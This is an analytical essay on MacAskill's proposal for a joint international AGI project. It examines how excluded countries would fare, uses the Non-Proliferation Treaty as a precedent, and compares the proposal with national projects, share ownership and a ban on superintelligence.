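MacAskill's nine founding states contain about 9% of the world's population. The other 91% would live with an AGI project their governments did not help found. A country is dependent on the project if it needs the project's AI, subordinate if it must obey the project to keep access to that AI, and excluded if it has no part in the project's decisions.

Dependence is common and often harmless. Kenya doesn't build airliners, but Boeing can't tell Kenya how to vote at the United Nations, because Kenyan airlines could buy from Airbus instead.

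Suppose a country buys all its AI abroad for $2 billion a year, and the AI is worth $20 billion a year to it. If several companies sell equally good AI and switching costs $1 billion, a seller could demand at most $1 billion worth of favours before the country left. If there is only one seller, but the country could build its own AI for $12 billion a year, the limit rises to $10 billion. If the seller also forbids it to build, the limit is $18 billion, everything the country gains from the purchase. In all three cases the country depends on foreign AI and has no vote on how the sellers behave, but its subordination grows from one case to the next. As Pettit's idea of domination implies, this is true even if the seller never makes a demand.

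A country could join the project and still be excluded from its board. The board MacAskill proposes has seats only for countries that provide more than 1% of the investment. For a $1 trillion training run, 1% would be $10 billion, about a third of what Kenya's government spends in a year.

### The offer to non-members

Under MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, non-members "in good standing" would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of 10% of the equity. To be in good standing, a non-member must have verifiably kept to the training limit and not attacked a member.

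Countries not in good standing would get none of these benefits, and the members would cut them out of AI-related trade. Once AI designs most products and schedules most ships, that could mean nearly all trade. The project itself would decide who was in good standing, by a two-thirds vote that the US could block. The draft treaty doesn't specify whether a country keeps its benefits while the members disagree about its standing.

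Even non-members in good standing would remain subordinate to the project. The draft lists the right to buy frontier chips only among the benefits of membership, so non-members would mostly have to run their AI on the project's servers, and the project could cut them off in minutes. Until the project had a decisive lead, a large customer such as India could retaliate by closing its own market. Once it had that lead, the project might make nearly everything it needed, and a boycott would hardly hurt it.

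The right to trade is also hard to enforce. A country could complain to the World Trade Organization, but its appeals body has not functioned since 2019. Even a country that wins can usually only raise its own tariffs, which puts little pressure on a partner that no longer needs to sell to it.

The equity would have value if the project paid out. Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal shares and half in proportion to population. The table is based on a profit of $1 trillion a year, with the 10% shared only among countries outside the founding group.

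| Country | Yearly payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $520 billion | $1,500 |
| India | $10 billion | $7 |
| Kenya | $650 million | $11 |
| Tuvalu | $270 million | $27,000 |

People outside the founding group would get about $13 each on average. Their governments would have invested nothing but would have given up the right to build frontier AI. The project could spend all its income on further training and report no profit. Non-members would then have no court to turn to, because the project would probably have legal immunity. A share of revenue would be harder to avoid paying than a share of profit, and money that the founders deposited abroad before the first training run would be safer still.

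The sovereignty promise matters most and is the hardest to enforce. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it difficult to imagine anything the US could say or do before gaining such a lead that would bind it afterwards. One possible exception is to build the promise into the AI, by forbidding it to help overthrow foreign governments and requiring it to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. But outsiders would need to inspect the model to know the rule was there, and current audits miss a lot. The founders might also refuse to build an AI that would resist them if they later changed their minds.

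The project might keep the promise simply because breaking it would do the project too much harm. Delaney points out that a country with a decisive lead could be sure of winning a confrontation but still suffer heavy losses, particularly if its opponent had some working nuclear weapons left. That offers some reassurance to Russia and China. Seven of the world's nine nuclear-armed states are outside MacAskill's founding group, but nearly all the other excluded states have no such protection.

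### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, is the closest precedent for this offer. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons. Other countries that joined promised never to acquire one and accepted inspections. In return they were to get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five were to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

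Countries without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Of those nine, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea first tested a weapon after announcing its withdrawal. Iraq and Libya secretly violated the treaty but never obtained a weapon.

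The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a weaker record. About thirty countries now run nuclear power plants, though suppliers restrict uranium enrichment technology because it can also make bomb fuel. The number of warheads worldwide fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to this decline than the treaty did. All five states still have arsenals, and China's is growing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

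In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the US had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the promise to disarm by bringing cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the Court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether any state had broken the promise. The judges split eight to eight on Britain's case, and the Court's president decided it with a casting vote.

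Countries without nuclear weapons had their best chance to bargain in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial 25-year term ended. They agreed to make the treaty permanent in exchange for further promises, including a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. MacAskill's interim terms would also expire, but his draft gives non-members no vote on what replaces them.

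Punishment for refusing the bargain was not always permanent. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers began to restrict nuclear exports. They exempted India from their main restriction in 2008, largely because the US wanted closer relations with it. A large country that refused MacAskill's terms might likewise expect a better offer later, but a small one could not.

Ukraine's experience is the most worrying for anyone relying on a promise of sovereignty. In 1994, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory. In return, the US, Britain and Russia promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The memorandum required the signatories to consult one another but did not require anyone to defend Ukraine.

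Countries without nuclear weapons at least dealt with several nuclear powers, which competed for their friendship. They could also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice and build weapons of their own. A single AGI project would have no competitors for excluded states to turn to, and its growing lead would make their threats to leave an agreement and build their own AI less believable every year.

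### Why keep most countries out?

Forethought's MacAskill wants a small founding group partly because fewer countries can reach an agreement faster. A worldwide democratic project would also require the US to give up much of its power. In their note on world government, he and his colleague Hadshar worry that pushing hard for one might lead the US to build AGI alone. Giving every country an equal vote would create another imbalance, since around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the US.

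They also think most of the benefit of sharing power comes from including the first few countries. Moving from a dictator to a coalition that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while expanding from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. They hope to gain a diversity of moral views, so that some of the people in charge are thoughtful and nobody can impose a single view.

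The paper's most controversial argument is that worldwide democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the eight countries the paper identifies as most likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

The survey appears to come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024). Pew counted anyone who approved of either military rule or a leader who could ignore parliament and the courts. Support ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, with a median of 31% across countries. MacAskill and Hadshar's 64% is probably so much higher because they weighted countries by population. If so, India accounts for more than half of it, and the figure for the other countries is just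 under 50%.

The survey shows that many people outside the likely founding states are open to undemocratic government at home, but not how their governments would vote on an AGI project's board. It also did not cover China, probably the most important case. People who say a system would be good may not want to install it, and when Pew asked people how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. Support for undemocratic government also exists among the likely founders. VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that US support for a strong leader (26%) and for military rule (15%) was higher than in half of the other countries.

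Other surveys are more encouraging. For *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli asked more than 42,000 people in 17 countries about different kinds of world government. Overall, a majority rejected the idea only when the question did not specify the kind of government and the researchers weighted all countries equally. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*, people in many countries backed a democratic version by large margins. Neither survey asked about AGI, but the results suggest that people distinguish between a world democracy and a world dictatorship.

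### The reply from outside

The argument about moral diversity is much less persuasive to someone in Kenya. Moving from one ruler to the nine founders would give about 760 million people some representation, and including the whole world would give it to another 7.4 billion. Disagreements between Germans and Americans might prevent a dictatorship, but they do not give Kenyans a say over the organization that controls their AI. MacAskill and Hadshar also correctly observe that neither kind of project would represent future people, animals or digital minds, but living Kenyans could vote, unlike most of those groups.

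In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect advanced AI to affect some poorer countries disproportionately because of long-standing vulnerabilities such as weak state institutions. An AI that replaced call-centre workers or advised rural clinics might therefore matter more there than in the countries that designed it. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarizes a similar argument by Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University. People outside the US and China already have little influence over safety standards, the values of frontier models or the languages they support, and Vashistha thinks they deserve a say in all three.

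Fear of authoritarian governments cannot justify excluding democracies. Sweden, for example, showed the least support for rule by a strong leader or the military in Pew's survey, but it is not a founder. MacAskill calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible one. The founders could still give non-members votes on a few matters that directly concern them, such as who is in good standing and whether the project has kept its sovereignty promise. These votes would take little power from the US and would not let authoritarian governments direct the research.

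### What outsiders have to bargain with

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but two countries control most of the infrastructure. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records indicate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. The other 18% is spread over the rest of the world, including the eight smaller founders. Per person, the US has received about 75 times as much as the world outside the US and China.

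Much of the computing power abroad also belongs to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A few excluded states have other leverage, most obviously Taiwan with its chip factories, but most have only their markets and their votes in international bodies.

Governments of middle powers have tried to reduce their dependence. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four large data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if every chip were twice as powerful as an H100, the four centres together would have less computing power than SpaceX's Colossus 2. In January 2026 Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, urged middle powers to act together instead of bargaining separately with great powers, and said Canada was working with other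 democracies on AI.

Researchers have proposed more ambitious coalitions, such as a group of "bridge powers" that would share the cost of pre-training frontier models. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. If a joint AGI project had an exclusive mandate, bridge powers could not train large models without its permission. No middle-power government appears to have asked for a say in such a project, perhaps because none is under way.

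### Theft, rival projects and sabotage

Excluded states might break the rules by stealing the project's model weights or by secretly training their own models on smuggled chips. A state that stole the weights would still need enough chips to run them, and it would fall behind again when the project trained its next model. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A state that gathered 660,000 H100s in one place could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about six weeks.

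MacAskill suggests that democracies could threaten to form an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European planemaker, to make the US accept a joint project. Outsiders could later make the same threat against the project, but only if they already had enough chips. They would also risk losing access and trade from the first large training run onward.

Excluded states could try to sabotage the project. "Superintelligence Strategy" (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that major powers will threaten to do this, and calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction. The sabotage would probably start with cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation, it would work by stopping the project before it succeeded.

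Delaney assumes that the US is ahead and breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone built superintelligence (70%), China would then delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage (60%), and the US would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that deterrence works as described.

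A joint project would change these numbers. Its greater lead might frighten China more, but China would also have to risk a war with nine allies. If the first probability rose to 80% and the second fell to 40%, the chance would fall to about 19%. The data centres in smaller member states might be more tempting targets than those in Texas. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract more attention from adversaries.

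The project's security measures could also make an attack more likely. Delaney thinks China might see no need for sabotage if it expected to copy American advances quickly, perhaps by stealing weights. A project that made theft impossible would remove this alternative. It would also be harder to spy on, so outsiders might have to guess how close it was to a decisive lead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing to build superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts their form of deterrence. They want governments to explain in advance what would provoke sabotage, start with mild measures and let rivals verify what they are doing. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An exclusive project with strong security could put Russia in that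 position.

Threats from outsiders are most useful while the project is still vulnerable and outsiders can see what it is doing. If they can't see, or if they believe they have only weeks left to act, the same threats make war more likely. The founders could reduce this danger by admitting Chinese and Russian inspectors to the data centres, even if those countries had no votes. The inspectors might learn something worth stealing, but their governments would have less reason to attack out of fear.

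Very few countries could use such threats. If China forced the project to slow down, Kenya would have more time to prepare for AGI, but it would still have no vote. If the dispute led to a nuclear war, Kenya would suffer the consequences despite having no part in the decision.

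## Joint project or national winner: which concentrates power more

For a country outside a joint AGI project, the alternative may be an AGI that a single foreign government or company controls. Supporters therefore argue that pooling would disperse power, even though it would create a monopoly. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some developer will gain a decisive lead whether or not a joint project exists.
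2. If that developer is a national one, fewer people will control it.
3. The members of a joint project would still share control after it had its lead.

If the first premise is false, a joint project creates a concentration of power that competition would have prevented. If the third is false, one member might end up with everything the others contributed.

Whether a joint project concentrates power more depends largely on the alternative. In Forethought's outline of a joint project, MacAskill expects such a project to restrain individual countries better than an American government project would. But he lists centralization and the abuse of power among its disadvantages compared with regulated private companies. He tentatively prefers the joint project to both alternatives.

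MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that the private alternative would last. In Forethought's note on world government, they predict that if a company leads the race to AGI, its government will step in, probably in haste and without foreign partners. The choice would then be between a project run by one government and a project run by several. They claim that the possibility of a world government makes a joint project more attractive, but not that a joint project is best overall.

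### Is anyone pulling far ahead?

In late 2026 the leading companies are close together. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives the two companies' models the same score.

The leading AI companies are only months ahead of their followers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best models whose weights anyone can download and found when a publicly available proprietary model first matched their scores. On 3 December, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The real gaps may be larger, because companies may have had stronger models that they hadn't released.

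China could also fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's output).

A lead of a few months matters more if AI speeds up AI research. After examining Anthropic's research for eleven weeks, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

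Similar scores today don't rule out a decisive lead later, because the same lead in time represents more progress once research speeds up. Suppose a follower is three months behind when the leader's research doubles in speed. Three months later, the follower reaches the same point and its research doubles in speed too. It is still three months behind, but that gap now equals six months of progress at the old pace. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

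The follower might catch up by copying, but leaders are trying to prevent that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redactions also make it hard for outsiders to judge how close an intelligence explosion is. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

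More than one AGI developer could survive as costs rise. In Forethought's article on a single Western project, Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers could split the revenue and each cover its costs. They also think governments could stop a leader from becoming unbeatable, for example by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

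The first premise is plausible, and more so than a year ago, but the evidence doesn't show that a decisive lead is inevitable. A joint project would be more likely to produce one, because MacAskill designed it to. If the largest data centre keeps doubling in power every seven months, training runs three times the usual size would equal about 11 months of growth, and runs ten times the usual size about 23. The ban on outside training would then stop law-abiding rivals from catching up.

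### How many people would be in control

MacAskill and Hadshar argue in Forethought's note that corporate governance was not designed to handle political power. Even if the chief executive did not take over, power would probably rest with the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society.

By one count, replacing a single ruler with a government that represents 100 million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude (10⁸). An American government project would represent about 340 million people, or 8.5 orders of magnitude, and the nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have about 760 million, or 8.9. The calculation is a good argument against dictatorship, but it hardly distinguishes a joint project from one run by a single large democracy.

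Being represented also gives voters little control. They choose a government every few years on many issues at once, and secrecy would prevent most of them from learning what an AGI project was doing. If only the heads of government count, a joint project would have nine people in charge instead of one. For ordinary decisions there would still be only one, because the US could make them alone.

A better argument for sharing control among several governments is that if one turns authoritarian, the others can resist. Even an elected American government might turn authoritarian, and in a purely American project no foreign government would have a vote or a key. But this advantage depends on the other governments still having some power when they need it.

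A private winner's own government could take it over, so MacAskill and Hadshar consider a company less likely than a government project to become a world government. Bostrom thinks a company and a government could each veto the other's abuses if both had substantial power of their own. A company can refuse an order, go to court or tell the public, and a government can regulate the company or block a product.

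The US government has already used some of this power. According to Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced the company to disable both. The episode shows that the government could restrain the company, with no sign that the reverse was true. It also offers foreigners little reassurance, since the order was meant to exclude them.

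The government and the company might check each other less in an intelligence explosion. Bostrom expects ordinary regulation to be too slow, so effective oversight might require officials to work unusually closely with the company, perhaps with the president's involvement. After months of making urgent decisions together, officials and executives might no longer be independent enough to expose each other.

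### Would shared control last?

Hadshar and Davidson ask in their Forethought article what would stop a single project from ignoring its checks and balances once it was extremely powerful, and say they had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough. They were writing about a Western project close to the US government, but a joint project has the same problem. Courts, treaty limits, inspectors and divided keys work best while the members can still make the project obey.

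Pooling resources in a joint project might make the eventual winner stronger if sharing later broke down. In Forethought's outline, MacAskill argues that the US would benefit from joining because it would share its costs, gain foreign talent, secure its chip supply and "entrench its dominance in AI". An American government that took over the project after AGI arrived would keep many of these benefits and have no Western competitor.

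Taking over a joint project would still be harder than misusing a national one. An American president would already control a national project. To seize a joint project, the president might have to break a treaty with eight allies, dismiss foreign engineers and send troops into data centres. Each step would give someone a chance to refuse, and the allies would have a clear reason to cut off supplies.

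An example with invented numbers shows how safe a joint project would have to be. Suppose a race has a 0.4 chance of giving someone a decisive lead, and a 0.5 chance that narrow control follows if it does. The overall risk of narrow control is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. If a joint project has a 0.8 chance of gaining such a lead, it is safer than the race only if the chance that narrow control follows is below 0.20 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. This limit is half the race's 0.5 because the joint project is twice as likely to gain the lead.

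The table varies the assumptions about the race and keeps the joint project's chance of a decisive lead at 0.8.

| Chance that a race gives someone a decisive lead | Chance that narrow control follows | Risk from the race | Joint project is safer if its own chance of narrow control is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

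Readers who expect the companies to stay close together should prefer the first row, and those who expect AI research to accelerate until one company gets far ahead of the rest should prefer the last. The third row might describe a race that ends with a government taking over the winner and a single leader directing it.

The voting rules could determine whether a joint project passes the test. The earlier rough estimate was a 20% chance that any one democratic leader has authoritarian ambitions. If such a leader succeeds whenever no other leader's agreement is needed, a US president who could act alone would account for 0.20 of the 0.25 risk allowed in the main example. The chance of a takeover by insiders or anyone else would then have to be below about 6%. If two independent leaders had to agree, the risk from leaders would fall to 4%, and the limit for everyone else would rise to about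 22%.

The calculation counts control by nine governments as a success, but a Kenyan might disagree, since Kenya would be at the mercy of the project whether one foreign government ran it or nine. For Kenya, the more relevant comparison may be between a 0.8 chance that somebody gains a decisive lead with a joint project and a 0.4 chance without one. A joint project would not reduce outsiders' subordination, but it could still be the better option if it treated them well or made a catastrophe less likely.

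### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess in their Forethought article is that centralizing Western AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but more confident that nobody should be sure centralizing is good.

They expect a merger to reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition can encourage them to publish safety research. A merger might prompt China to speed up. If leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause later, even with a larger lead.

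The effect on security is also unclear. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, although the US government could help several companies protect themselves well enough.

This assessment concerns a single project working closely with one government, not an international project. A joint project would answer to several governments, which removes part of the objection. The loss of competitors would be just as serious, and China would have similar reasons to speed up unless it joined. Security might be worse. Bostrom doubts that an international laboratory could prevent espionage if it had staff from many countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection.

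Hadshar co-wrote both this article and the note on world government, and the two are consistent. The note is about what would be desirable if the first AGI project became a world government, while the article also covers ways to prevent any project from becoming that powerful.

The article mentions a compromise in which several companies continue to develop AI but need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable models. Several governments could run that body together. It would have great power over the companies, and someone might try to capture it. But it would have no models of its own, so a government that took it over would gain the right to stop other people's training runs without gaining an AGI.

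### Selling shares in AGI to the world

Bostrom proposes spreading control through share ownership. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under national law and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares. Governments would promise not to confiscate the companies' property. Even rival countries could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. This would be quicker to arrange than a treaty, because companies, stock exchanges and property law already exist.

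Bostrom argues that worldwide stock ownership of an AGI project would be more equal than nationalization in the US. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared the project equally and everyone else had nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide stock ownership, starting from a measured figure of about 0.89 for all wealth and raising it because stocks are more concentrated.

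The same method gives very different results for MacAskill's joint project, depending on what it measures. If the founders shared 67% of the profits in proportion to their investments and the rest went evenly to everyone else in the world, the coefficient would be about 0.60. If only the founders held shares, it would be 0.94. For ordinary decisions, which the US could make alone, it would be 0.96, the same as for nationalization. A joint project could distribute money much more equally than the stock market does and still leave one country in charge of ordinary decisions.

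Shareholding has the same weakness, as Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing shows. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, and public shareholders split the other 49.9%. Anthropic warns in the filing that these shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Public votes decide what happens to the founders' share only if most of the founders can't agree.

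A separate trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Public shareholders don't choose the trust's members, and one of its five seats was empty when the company filed to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company and can overrule the trust if the company's employees support them. The trust may still restrain the founders, but a pension fund in Kenya that buys Anthropic shares gets a claim on the profits and almost no say in what the company builds.

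Bostrom wants voting rights to be widely distributed, so Anthropic falls well short of his ideal. But he also allows for founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, which could concentrate voting power in much the same way. If 0.1% of a company's shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 0.1% would have just over half the votes.

Founders may have little reason to give up more control, because investors will buy shares without it. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November and expected to keep about $117 billion from selling shares. For shareholders to be a real check, governments would probably have to require voting shares by law or buy enough shares to demand them. Wide ownership might still make foreign governments less inclined to sabotage a company, since they and their citizens would lose money.

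### Building no superintelligence at all

Some people reject both options. Andrea Miotti, who helped write the MAGIC proposal in 2023, now argues in an essay for an international treaty that would prohibit superintelligence. He thinks nobody knows how to control such a system, so it makes little difference who owns it. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) similarly describes AGI as "power-absorbing rather than power-granting", meaning that it would take power from the people who built it.

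Plans for a national winner and for a joint project both assume that developers can make AI obey somebody. If they can't, arguments about who would control either one are irrelevant. Even someone who thinks they probably can might support a ban on superintelligence, which could also prevent people from using it to dominate others.

Miotti believes a ban is enforceable because few companies make advanced chips and the equipment for them, and because satellites can detect large data centres. He warns that this may change within years as algorithms and chips improve. Under his plan, signatories could use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside the treaty from developing superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement goes further, allowing narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities as a last resort.

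A ban would also concentrate some power. Aguirre's suggested tools include a chip that needs a new licence after a set amount of computation. Whoever issued the licences could switch off data centres around the world, including those that hospitals relied on. But the enforcing body would not have a superintelligence, so its members and suppliers would have a much better chance of restraining it than of restraining an AGI project. The greater danger might be a secret violator, who could gain a decisive lead while everyone else complied.

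A ban on superintelligence has political support but is far from becoming policy. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators have introduced bills to ban superintelligence in the US and the UK. In September, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked their government to back the UK bill. The government considered it the wrong approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).
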